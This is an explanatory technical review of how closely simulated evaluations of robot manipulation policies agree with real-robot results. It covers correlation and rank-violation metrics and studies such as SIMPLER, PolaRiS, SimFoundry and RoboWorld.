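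The physics gap is the difference between how objects move, bend, slide and touch in simulation and in reality. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) trained policies on simulated demonstrations and ran them on a real robot. The policy succeeded in 85% of real wiping attempts when a multimodal language model had estimated the objects' physical properties, and in 51% with implausible default properties. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot trained in simulation to handle cardboard objects failed mostly because the objects slipped. Real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, so it offers less grip than the rigid box in the simulator.

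These gaps would do little harm to a comparison if they lowered every policy's score equally. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, and bᵢ the amount by which the simulator underestimates it. If policy A is really better than policy B, the simulator puts them in the wrong order when

b_A − b_B > R_A − R_B.

In SIMPLER's drawer tests, simulation reversed the ranking of two policies. On the real robot, a copy of the RT-1 policy saved 15% of the way through training succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 63.0% for a related policy called RT-1-X. In simulation, the RT-1 copy's success rate was 23.1 points lower, at 56.5%, while RT-1-X's was only 3.3 points lower, at 59.7%. Running more simulated episodes would not have corrected the ranking, because that reduces chance error but not the gaps between simulated and real success rates.

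### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually report two numbers for how well a simulator matches reality. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If Sᵢ is the simulated success rate of policy i, and R̄ and S̄ are the average real and simulated rates, then

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ).

The Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. A simulator that halves every real-robot score still has an r of 1, because the points lie on a straight line.

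Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, because a developer mainly needs the policies in the right order. For each pair of policies, the violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders the pair differently from reality, and 0 if it orders them the same way. MMRV takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

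A score of 0 means that every pair of policies is in the right order. Swapping two policies that differ by 40 points in reality raises the score far more than swapping two that differ by one point.

Suppose three policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The real average is 0.533 and the simulated average is 0.4. The numerator of r is 0.14 and the denominator is √(0.187 × 0.14), or about 0.162, so r is about 0.87. The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, and their real results differ by 0.2. It correctly ranks C last. MMRV is therefore (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

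The policy that scored best in this simulator was not the best on real robots, even though simulated and real results had a correlation of r = 0.87.

### Why a few very different policies agree easily

A high r is easy to obtain with few policies. If the real and simulated scores of three policies were independent draws from normal distributions, r would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for five policies. A simulator that ordered three policies at random would have an MMRV of 0 one time in six. *DREAM* (2026), which compared three policies in a simulated reconstruction of a real scene, reports an MMRV of 0 on both of its tasks and r values of 0.98 and 0.99, but its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. The MMRV and r values are encouraging, but three policies are too few to show how well the simulator would predict the results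 of others.

One unusually good or bad policy can also produce most of the correlation. The RoboDojo benchmark has a simulated part and a real part, and *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* lists success rates in both for nine policies. The correlation between the simulated and real rates is r = 0.71. π0.5 had the highest rate in both parts, and every other policy succeeded in fewer than 5% of real episodes. Without π0.5, r drops to 0.19. The simulator may not be the cause of this weak correlation, because the two parts test partly different abilities, but 0.71 is a poor guide to how well the results agree for the other eight policies.

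Near-equal policies cause a different problem, because the real scores contain chance error too. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, and each measured real rate has a standard error of e. Even with perfect simulated scores, r would typically be only about

σ / √(σ² + e²).

With 50 real trials per policy, the standard error e of each measured success rate is about 0.07. If the policies' true success rates vary widely, with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, a perfect simulator's results would have a correlation r of about 0.96 with the real results. If the policies are similar, with σ = 0.05, r would be about 0.58. A low r among similar policies is therefore weak evidence against a simulator.

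MMRV has the opposite problem, because it cannot exceed the difference in real success rate between the best and worst policies. If five policies had real success rates of 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, a simulator that reversed their order completely would have an MMRV of only 0.032. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid choosing a much worse policy, but it means that a low MMRV does not show that a simulator can detect a two-point improvement. Developers often want to know whether it can, and the only way to find out is to run many more real trials of similar policies.

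### How SIMPLER copies a real set-up

With SIMPLER (code released as SimplerEnv), Li and colleagues tried to make simulated tests realistic enough to rank policies without building an exact copy of each real scene. It covers two common set-ups, Google's mobile robot and the small WidowX arm.

To close the control gap, Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator without letting a policy correct the arm. At each moment t, they compared the simulated gripper position x′ₜ with the real one xₜ, and the simulated rotation with the real one. The error to minimise was

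L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ (rotation error at t).

Over three rounds, a search program tried different stiffness and damping settings, kept the best, and narrowed the range for the next round. It used only existing recordings.

For the visual gap, Li and colleagues took a frame from a video of the real test and used an image-editing tool to erase the robot and the movable objects. The simulator then drew only the arm and the objects, and pasted them over the photograph. If M is 1 at pixels that show the arm or an object and 0 elsewhere, the policy receives the image

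M × simulated image + (1 − M) × real photograph.

They also projected colours from photographs of real objects onto the 3D models and adjusted the colours of the arm. The real Google robot's arm looks different as it moves through the light, so they ran each test with four versions of the arm's colours and averaged the results.

Less effort went into the physics. Each object had a uniform density and a friction value typical of its material. The cabinet with drawers took the most work because its moving parts had to be modelled by hand.

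### What the paired tests found

Li and colleagues compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 episodes. The main comparison used six policies on the Google robot, in tasks such as picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The table shows the average agreement over these three kinds of task. It also shows the agreement when the simulator varied backgrounds, lighting, table textures and extra objects at random instead of matching the real scene. The last row uses each policy's prediction error on recorded demonstrations instead of a simulator.

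| Method | MMRV | r |
|---|---|---|
| Matched visuals | 0.056 | 0.924 |
| Randomised visuals | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.375 | 0.308 |

The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures for the drawer tasks. With those figures, the averages would be 0.066 and 0.915 for matched visuals and 0.172 and 0.861 for randomised ones, so the order of the methods stays the same.

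Randomised visuals helped policies that trained on them, but they make a poorer test. An average over many unfamiliar scenes partly measures how well a policy handles unusual images, which some capable policies do badly. In the randomised drawer tests, RT-2-X had the highest success rate, 35.3%, ahead of the fully trained RT-1 at 32.3%. On the real robot, however, RT-1 succeeded 87.0% of the time and RT-2-X 48.1%.

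The six policies differed widely, which makes high agreement between simulated and real results easier to reach. Their success rates at picking up the can on the real robot ranged from 13.3% to 92.0%. One policy was an RT-1 checkpoint from the very beginning of training, and the operators stopped its real drawer test after two attempts because they feared it would damage the robot.

Among the best policies, the agreement disappears. In the can test, the simulator reversed the order of the top three:

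| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |

Even so, r was 0.976 and MMRV 0.031 for this task. With 75 real trials per policy, the 6.7-point gap between the two versions of RT-1 could easily be chance, so the real trials do not show which version is better either.

The WidowX tests had only three policies and 24 real trials per task. For stacking blocks, the reported r is 1.000. Two of the policies never succeeded in either setting, and the third succeeded in three of 24 real trials and about 4% of simulated ones. When two policies score zero in both settings, r is exactly 1 if the third succeeds at all in both, however far apart its real and simulated success rates are.

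SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changing the scene. Both in simulation and on the real robot, moving the camera reduced the success rates of two versions of RT-1 far more than new lighting or extra objects did. The researchers had noticed that Octo-Base was more sensitive than RT-1-X to the simulated arm's colours, so they wrapped the real arm in gift paper to check. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero, and RT-1-X's from 76.0% to 52.0%. This is stronger evidence than another correlation, because the result had appeared in simulation before anyone tested it on the robot.

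### Which parts of the copy mattered

Li and colleagues then deliberately made the simulated copy worse to see which parts the agreement depended on. Worse controller settings raised the MMRV for picking up the can from 0.031 to 0.070 in one case and 0.100 in another.

For the visual gap, they tested different combinations with three policies on the drawer tasks:

| What matched the real scene | MMRV | Average difference from real success |
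|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 27.2 points |
| Background | 0.087 | 19.8 points |
| Background and drawer | 0.142 | 25.3 points |
| Background, drawer and arm | 0.050 | 13.6 points |

Matching the background and the drawer but not the arm produced a worse ranking than matching nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that a partly realistic image can confuse a policy more than a uniformly artificial one. With only three policies, one swapped pair changes MMRV a lot, so the differences in the table are rough.

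Changing the physics had much less effect. Varying the mass of the can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper from 0.25 to 2.0 left the MMRV at 0.031 every time, with r between 0.957 and 0.990. Varying the friction of the drawer joints raised the MMRV from 0.055 to 0.105 at one of six settings and left it unchanged at the others. Individual success rates changed by up to 15%.

Replacing the physics engine also preserved most of the ranking but changed the scores. With randomised visuals, the fully trained RT-1 picked up the can in 89.8% of episodes in the SAPIEN simulator and 41.0% in Isaac Sim, compared with 85.3% on the real robot. Across five policies, success rates for this task in Isaac Sim still correlated with the real ones (r = 0.973).

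These results fit the tasks Li and colleagues chose. A gripper can hold a light can over a wide range of friction values, but flipping a cardboard box or wiping a surface depends on how hard the surfaces press together and how they deform. SIMPLER mostly contains rigid objects because current engines simulate them best, so its physics test provides little evidence about cloth, sponges or tight insertions. The pasted photograph also requires a fixed camera and leaves out the shadows that objects would cast on it.

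*AutoEval* (2025), a later paper by a group that included two of SIMPLER's developers, tested six policies 50 times each per task on a real WidowX robot and in SIMPLER, using a new simulated drawer scene. The simulated results matched the real ones well for opening the drawer. But Open-π0, a public reproduction of π0, did very badly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink, although it had a high success rate at the same task in reality. The paper concludes that the remaining gaps between simulation and reality affect different policies differently, as in the inequality above. The comparison left out the cloth-folding task because SIMPLER's simulator could not model cloth.

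### Comparing three simulators in 2026

Studies that introduce a simulator usually test it on their own choice of tasks and policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) instead compared three simulators against the same real robot. The simulators were SIMPLER, REALM (the suite by Sedlacek and colleagues) and VLA-Arena, which runs on the MuJoCo engine. The study used nine tabletop tasks, including picking, rotating and opening objects, and matched the skill, camera view, action type and success rule as closely as possible in each simulator. The five policies were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T.

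The researchers ran every policy under changes to visual appearance, layout, instruction wording and the object to be handled. They measured agreement separately for each kind of change, then took the average.

| Simulator | Average r | Average MMRV | Weakest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | Wording (r = 0.086) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | Appearance (r = 0.241) |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | Appearance (r = 0.672) |
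| REALM, after light fine-tuning | 0.878 | 0.015 | Not reported |

SIMPLER's r in the later study is far below the 0.924 reported in its own paper. The two results are compatible, because that study used a different robot, different policies and different tasks. A simulator that agrees closely with real results on one set of tasks may agree less well on another.

The study also asked whether the same changes do the most damage in both worlds. For each policy, it rescaled the success rates so that the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1:

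I = (highest rate − rate under this change) / (highest rate − lowest rate).

If a policy succeeds 70% of the time with new lighting, 60% with new wording, 40% with a new layout and 30% with a new object, the values are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, where 0 marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful. On the real robot, the averages over the five policies were 0.01 for appearance, 0.24 for wording, 0.68 for layout and 1.00 for unseen objects. The order was the same in REALM, although it overstated the effect of wording (0.47). In VLA-Arena, layout was the most harmful change and unseen objects averaged only 0.30, so a developer relying on it might have spent time fixing the wrong weakness.

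One method is to fine-tune each policy on a few demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. A policy trained on real images may fail in simulation because simulated images look different, and fine-tuning should remove this problem while preserving the differences in skill between policies. In REALM, this raised the correlation (r) between simulated and real results from 0.785 to 0.878. The π policies sometimes did worse on the cube-stacking task after fine-tuning, but the simulated results matched the real ones better overall.

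Simulation results agreed best with real results when the policies were fine-tuned on ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the policy ranking was still reasonable, but sensitivity to scene changes matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The policies had probably begun to memorise the simulated tasks, so changes such as a reworded instruction no longer affected them as they would in reality.

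The improvement calls for caution. The real tests had only five attempts for each combination of policy, task and change, or 45 per policy for each kind of change. With 45 attempts, the 95% margin of error for a policy that succeeds half the time is about 15 percentage points, so part of the disagreement between simulated and real results must come from the real trials. The study also compared different amounts of fine-tuning against the same real results, and the best of several options tends to look better on the results used to choose it than it would on new ones. Fine-tuning also means the simulator tests an altered copy of the policy. If entrants to a public benchmark did the fine-tuning themselves, it would open the same loophole as SimplerEnv's lack of limits on training data.

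A smaller experiment tested whether mismatched objects explain why simulators disagree. The researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects, each with some fine-tuning. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. The researchers conclude that a simulator's overall realism matters more than matching objects exactly, which is a broad conclusion from one task in one simulator.

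### X2Real and the limits of retrying

X Square Robot put more effort into the control gap in X2Real, the benchmark it published in September 2026. The company recorded the commands of a person steering its two-armed robot, replayed them in simulation, and searched for the stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the real path. Its error measure gave extra weight to the largest deviations, since an average can hide a brief but harmful one. The fitted simulated arm stayed within millimetres of the real one. The company then copied a real test booth in simulation, matching the lights, objects and robot by hand.

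The study trained a policy called Wall-OSS-0.5 on real demonstrations only and tested it on eight tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. The main correlation it reports (r = 0.84) is for progress scores, which give partial credit for completed steps.

| Tasks | r for success | r for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| All eight, including three that need precision | 0.74 | 0.84 |

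Each point in this comparison is a different task performed by the same policy. The correlation therefore shows that tasks that are hard in reality tend to be hard in the simulator. It gives no evidence that X2Real would rank two policies correctly, which is what SIMPLER's correlation was meant to measure. X Square Robot then ranks four policies across its simulated tasks, but the paired test cannot support that ranking.

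A policy can have fairly similar success rates in simulation and on a real robot but behave differently in individual episodes. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real episodes and 80% of simulated ones. On the real robot it succeeded on the first try, but in the simulator it typically needed about ten tries to pick up the spoon, which the generous time limit allowed.

Retrying did not help with more delicate objects. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. After a failed attempt, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold up, and the policy's training data did not include glasses in that state. A small error in control or contact therefore had little effect on the spoon task but led to failure in this one.

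Yang and colleagues proposed a check for such cases in 2025. Besides comparing success rates, a tester can measure how much the simulated paths differ from the real ones, treating each path as a sample from a distribution of movements. The ten attempts with the spoon would stand out in this comparison. X Square Robot also warns that the controller settings that best reproduce an arm's free movement may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact, where the arm's behaviour depends on the objects it pushes against.

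### Which results carry over

Agreement between simulated and real results depends on the task, even within one family of simulated scenes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated tests with real results from RoboArena, a shared evaluation on physical robots. For picking up objects, the correlation (r) was 0.96, based on 752 real attempts. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but there were fewer real attempts and the estimates were much less certain. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested cluttered scenes in which other objects partly hide the target. Across five policies, r was 0.79, but the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on real robots. The comparison used 1,000 simulated episodes per policy and 295 real episodes in total.

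Success rates in simulation can correlate with those on real robots even when rates of safety violations do not. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in cluttered scenes and at a cabinet, with 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on a real arm for each combination of policy and condition. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task, 0.88 for completing it safely, and only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. One policy, a version of GR00T, knocked an object over before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm. A developer could have discovered this problem in simulation, but could not have used the simulator to estimate how often it would happen on a real robot.

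## Do scenes rebuilt from real places, or simulated by video models, predict better?

In SIMPLER and X2Real, people had to match the cameras, lighting, objects and robot settings to a real scene. Two newer methods start from recordings. One turns a video of a real place into a 3D scene that a physics engine can run. The other trains a neural network to generate the next camera images from the robot's movements, without a physics engine. Both have ranked widely different policies in nearly the right order. In one direct comparison, rebuilt scenes predicted real results much better than LIBERO scores did. But simulated success rates are often wrong, and most tests covered only a few policies.

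### From a video to a simulated scene

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, rebuild a place in five steps:

1. A person puts a printed board of known size in the scene and films it for two to five minutes. The board sets the scale and orientation.
2. Software calculates where the camera was in each frame and fits a Gaussian splatting model to the video.
3. The program extracts solid surfaces from this model, which the physics engine needs to compute contact.
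4. An image-to-3D network turns photographs of each movable object into a 3D model.
5. The user places the objects and the robot in the scene, estimates the objects' masses and defines success. Most other physical settings keep the simulator's defaults.

A new scene usually takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total.

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged patches, each with a position, orientation, size, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the renderer blends the patches along the line of sight, starting with the nearest:

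C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th patch and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest patch belongs to a mug and has an opacity of 0.9, it supplies 90% of the pixel's colour, and the table behind it supplies at most 10%. Fitting adjusts all the patches until the drawn images match the video frames as closely as possible.

The finished model can be viewed from any angle, so a policy can use a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which SIMPLER's pasted photographs do not allow. To make the arm move, PolaRiS attaches each patch to a segment of the arm. When the joints turn, a patch at point p moves to p′ = Rp + t, where R and t are the rotation and shift of its segment.

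The patches determine only how the scene looks. In *DREAM*, which rebuilds scenes in a similar way, the physics engine simulates only the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground surface. Everything else is visible but has no physics, so the arm could pass through a shelf.

### PolaRiS and the LIBERO score

Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes at two universities. The tasks included putting food in a bowl, stacking blocks on a tray and moving a sponge into a pan. They tested four VLAs trained on DROID: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and PaliGemma-binning. Each policy had 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per scene, making 480 real attempts across the four policies. The researchers scored real and simulated attempts with the same checklist, which gave partial credit.

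Before the simulated tests, they fine-tuned each policy for 1,000 steps on 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other rebuilt scenes, which shared no objects or tasks with the test scenes. As with REALM, the aim was to adapt the policies to simulated images.

An experiment with π0-FAST suggests that simulated images were the main problem. Simulated arm movements combined with real images did not reduce its success, but simulated images combined with real arm movements reduced it by about 25%. But the first test used real objects, so it did not check how well the simulator models contact.

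The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged r = 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The average is about as high as it could be when each real score comes from only 20 attempts. If the policies' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, even a perfect simulator would typically reach only about 0.91.

Jain and colleagues tested whether LIBERO, a hand-designed suite, predicts real performance, and found a poor correlation. They fine-tuned the same policies for 50,000 steps on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, and ran 4,500 episodes per policy. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to strong. The researchers also tried shorter fine-tuning and reported the version that agreed best with the real results. The LIBERO test used about ten times as much compute as PolaRiS.

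More episodes would not have helped much, because the margin of error at 4,500 episodes was already only about 0.8 percentage points.

PolaRiS and LIBERO differ in more than realism. After 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, a LIBERO score mainly shows how well a policy has learned LIBERO's tasks, and a weak policy can catch up during that training. PolaRiS uses the same tasks and robot set-up as the real tests, with much less fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that cruder versions of their rebuilt scenes, including some without textures, still agreed fairly well with the real results after fine-tuning, although the Gaussian splatting version did best. Much of PolaRiS's advantage over LIBERO may therefore come from matching the real tasks and set-up rather than from photographic realism. The experiment did not include RLBench or CALVIN.

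Two other predictors also did badly. A policy's prediction error on recorded demonstrations had little relation to its real performance. The video model Ctrl-World put the policies in the wrong order (MMRV 0.22), even when people scored its videos. Objects in the videos often changed in impossible ways when the robot touched them.

PolaRiS needs fine-tuning, because without it the agreement was too low to rank the policies accurately. A few hundred steps helped substantially, but too much fine-tuning made the agreement worse, as in the REALM study. Also including demonstrations of the test tasks added little benefit, so users can add a new scene without recording demonstrations there.

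### SimFoundry and policies without fine-tuning

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process. Its program takes one video, identifies the objects, and removes them from the image one at a time, filling in the background behind each. It then builds a 3D model of each object. A vision-language model estimates mass and friction and how drawers and doors move. The program takes about five minutes per object, and a person can correct the positions in about three more. The researchers made these corrections mainly for comparisons with real robots.

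They tested five general-purpose policies on four simpler tasks. On three harder tasks, they tested three policies that they had fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. Each policy had 25 real and 25 simulated attempts per task, for a total of 725 real attempts. None of the policies had trained on data from the simulator. The average r was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018, but the simulated success rates were accurate only on the simpler tasks.

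| Tasks | Average real success | Average simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Four simpler tasks | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Three harder tasks | 49.8% | 14.0% |

The results for the four simpler tasks are strong evidence that SimFoundry can compare policies. π0.5 was best or tied for best on all four, but excluding it lowers the average r only from 0.92 to 0.90.

The high correlations on the harder tasks are much weaker evidence of predictive accuracy. One task was to open a bin, throw away a cup and close the bin. The three policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real attempts, and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated ones. The reported r of 0.910 therefore depends on one success in 75 simulated attempts.

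Ranawaka and colleagues tried to improve these tests by starting the simulated robot partway through the task, for example with the drawer already open. This raised the average r on the harder tasks from 0.902 to 0.951. The real robot still had to do the whole task, so the higher r does not show that the simulator became more accurate.

Ranawaka and colleagues also rebuilt their scenes with PolaRiS and tested the same policies there without its fine-tuning step. The average r was about 0.31 over the six tasks where it could be calculated. Simulated scores were usually far too low. For example, π0.5 put a marker in a cup in 92% of real attempts but only 4% of simulated ones. Jain and colleagues had already reported that PolaRiS needs fine-tuning, so the comparison leaves out an essential part of their method. A fine-tuned version of π0.5 supplied with PolaRiS scored higher in these scenes,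 but Ranawaka and colleagues excluded it. The comparison still shows an advantage of SimFoundry, which can test a policy without altering it.

### Adding variety to a rebuilt scene

A rebuilt scene copies one place, so it can contain less variety than a hand-designed benchmark. SimFoundry can generate variants with different objects, layouts or tasks, which Ranawaka and colleagues call digital cousins. To test whether object variety helps, they trained policies on simulated demonstrations with either the copied objects alone or the copied objects plus nine variants, then ran the policies on two real robots, with three tasks each. The table shows the average success rates.

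| Objects in the real test | Trained on copied objects only | Trained with nine variants added |
|---|---|---|
| The objects that SimFoundry had copied | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| Objects absent from training | 21.5% | 37.7% |

A large part of the second gain came from one task, putting a pot on a stove, where success with unfamiliar pots rose from 14% to 64%. The improvement was uneven, with rates of 38%, 16% and 64% for one, three and nine variants. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so some of this variation is probably chance. The two-armed robot's policies all trained on 1,000 demonstrations, however many variants there were, so that robot's gains did not come from extra data.

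The same experiment shows that SimFoundry can underestimate or overestimate a policy, depending on where the policy trained. Policies trained on real data usually did worse in SimFoundry's harder scenes than on the real robot. But on the two-armed version of the bin task, a policy trained in simulation succeeded 97% of the time in SimFoundry and 28% on the real robot. A developer therefore cannot correct SimFoundry's scores by adding a fixed amount.

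### Toys, ropes and other soft objects

PolaRiS, SimFoundry's paired tests and DREAM mainly involve rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) evaluates policies on three tasks that depend heavily on contact: packing a plush toy into a small box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target position.

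Their simulator models each soft object as points joined by springs. A person handles the object on video, and a program adjusts the stiffness of the springs until the simulated object moves the same way. The researchers scanned the scene with a phone, so the program also corrects the colours of the rebuilt scene to match those of the robot's cameras. It changes each pixel's colour p to f₀ + f₁p + f₂p², with coefficients chosen to make the rendered images match real ones.

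Zhang and colleagues trained four types of policy on 39 to 60 real demonstrations per task, with no simulated data, and tested versions saved at different stages of training. Each version had 20 attempts at packing the toy, 27 at threading the rope or 16 at pushing the block. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success.

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope threading | Block pushing |
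|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour matching | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator | Not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Fitting the physics helped most with the toy and hardly mattered for the rigid block. Colour matching helped with every task, and it may have provided some of the benefit that fine-tuning provides in PolaRiS. These policies were also trained in the workspace where they were tested, which makes their task easier than a general policy's task in a new scene.

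Comparing versions of one policy at different stages of training makes a high r easier to reach, because early versions are often much worse. Such comparisons are also a realistic use of a simulator. For one policy that packed the toy, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot, so a developer could have used the simulator to choose the better version.

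Zhang and colleagues also replayed the commands from about 900 real attempts in the simulator, to separate errors in physics from errors in images. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 79% of attempts at toy packing, 87% at the rope task and 91% at block pushing. For the toy, 37 real failures succeeded in simulation and 25 real successes failed, so the simulator slightly overestimated success. For the block, 17 real successes failed in simulation and only one real failure succeeded.

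### Video models as simulators

A video model learns from recordings which images usually follow which robot movements. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, trained one on DROID and tested eight policies with it:

1. The test starts with the first camera images from a real attempt in RoboArena.
2. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and outputs its next movements.
3. A program calculates where those movements would take the gripper, and the video model generates the next images for two fixed cameras and one wrist camera.
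4. The policy receives the generated images, and the loop continues for 30 seconds of video.
5. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, looks at one frame per second and scores the attempt from 0 to 5.

The video model is not given the instruction, so it cannot simply generate a video of the task being completed. Its main weakness is that errors build up, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Jeon and colleagues reduced this build-up by training the model partly on its own imperfect predictions. They mixed in recorded images so that the model would still learn the true effect of each movement.

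RoboWorld produced 4,186 videos in about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.4 GPU-minutes each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a different scale, so the correlation does not show whether RoboWorld's scores run high or low. It also gives little information about any single task, because it is based on overall averages.

The correlation depends on which model judges the videos and how it scores them. If a cup vanishes from the video just as the gripper touches it, pass-or-fail scoring would count that as a policy failure. Jeon and colleagues' scoring guide gives 3 points when the video goes wrong at first contact, 4 when it goes wrong during handling, and 5 for success. With GPT-4o as the judge, r was 0.901 using plain success rates. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, r was 0.944 with the scoring guide and 0.876 without it. The order of the policies stayed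 largely the same.

Partial credit is reasonable for ranking policies that often fail to reach the right object, but less suitable for policies that differ in how firmly they grasp or how precisely they place things. If the video goes wrong at contact, a secure grasp and one that would have slipped both get 3 points. The judge also scores the two halves of the video separately and keeps the higher score, so a policy that completes the task and then undoes it could still get full marks.

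Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The correlation with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard was still 0.970. They suggest that such tests could help evaluate policies before deployment in these places, but they did not test a robot in any of them. The policies ranked in much the same order when the background changed, but this could also happen if the video model failed to reproduce the special difficulties of a mine.

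RoboWorld's success is compatible with Ctrl-World's poor result in PolaRiS because the two studies used different video models, policies, starting scenes and scoring methods. RoboWorld's correlation also rose with the number of attempts, and PolaRiS covered only six scenes. Jeon and colleagues compared the two video models directly on speed and image quality. With the same number of processing steps, RoboWorld's model generated 15.3 frames per second and Ctrl-World generated 5.7.

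*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model for each task. Each model was trained on about 600 recordings of people moving a two-armed robot without a set goal, which took one person about six hours to collect. The simulator runs at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card and can remain stable for more than ten minutes.

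The study compared four types of policy, including versions from different stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile of small pieces. Each version started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the real robot. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on every task except block pushing. The starting arrangements came from the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the test does not show how well the simulator handles unfamiliar ones.

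Other evidence also suggests that the model captures useful physics. Wang and colleagues trained policies for real robots on demonstrations recorded inside the simulator. One type of policy had an average task score of 87.9% with these demonstrations and 90.3% with the same number of real ones. The gap was larger for π0.5, which scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones.

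Recording the training data takes almost as much robot time as a moderately large real test. At two minutes per attempt, six hours is enough for 180 real trials. The simulator is worth building for testing many policies on the same task, but offers little advantage for a single comparison.

### How much the agreement proves

The table summarises the size of each paired test and the direction of the simulator's errors.

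| Study | Policies | Tasks | Real trials | Simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 480 | Usually far too low without fine-tuning |
| SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 to 5 per task | 7 | 725 | About right on simpler tasks, far too low on harder ones |
| Soft objects, Zhang and colleagues | 4 types, in 12 to 16 versions per task | 3 | About 900 | In replays, slightly high for the toy and low for the block |
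| *DREAM* | 3 | 2 | 90 | 7 to 14 points low, with one exception |
| RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Many, from RoboArena | None of its own | Different scale from the real scores |
| Interactive World Simulator, Wang and colleagues | 4 types, in several versions | 4 | 20 per version and task | Slightly high on three tasks |

DREAM's paired test is the smallest among the five studies that ran their own real trials. It was mainly meant to check a system that uses a planner to generate training demonstrations in the rebuilt scene. π0.5 put a block in a bowl in 14 of 15 real attempts after training on 1,000 generated demonstrations, and in 13 of 15 after training on 100 human demonstrations. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, did worse with generated data on a two-step fruit-packing task, succeeding in 1 of 15 attempts instead of 4. These results do not show that the rebuilt scene is accurate enough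 to replace real tests.

Rebuilt scenes follow consistent physical rules, but a person or program has to guess the mass, friction and stiffness of the objects in them. Video models do not need these numbers, but nothing in the method prevents a mug from vanishing or changing shape. Evaluators can also use exact object positions to check success in a rebuilt scene, whereas RoboWorld relies on a model that judges images.

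Someone has to film a kitchen before it can be rebuilt, and SimFoundry currently handles only tabletop-style layouts. RoboWorld can start from a single set of camera images, but its video model has to be trained on many recordings of the same type of robot. With either method, a person still has to choose which places and tasks to test, so a good match in six filmed scenes leaves the success rate in other homes unknown.

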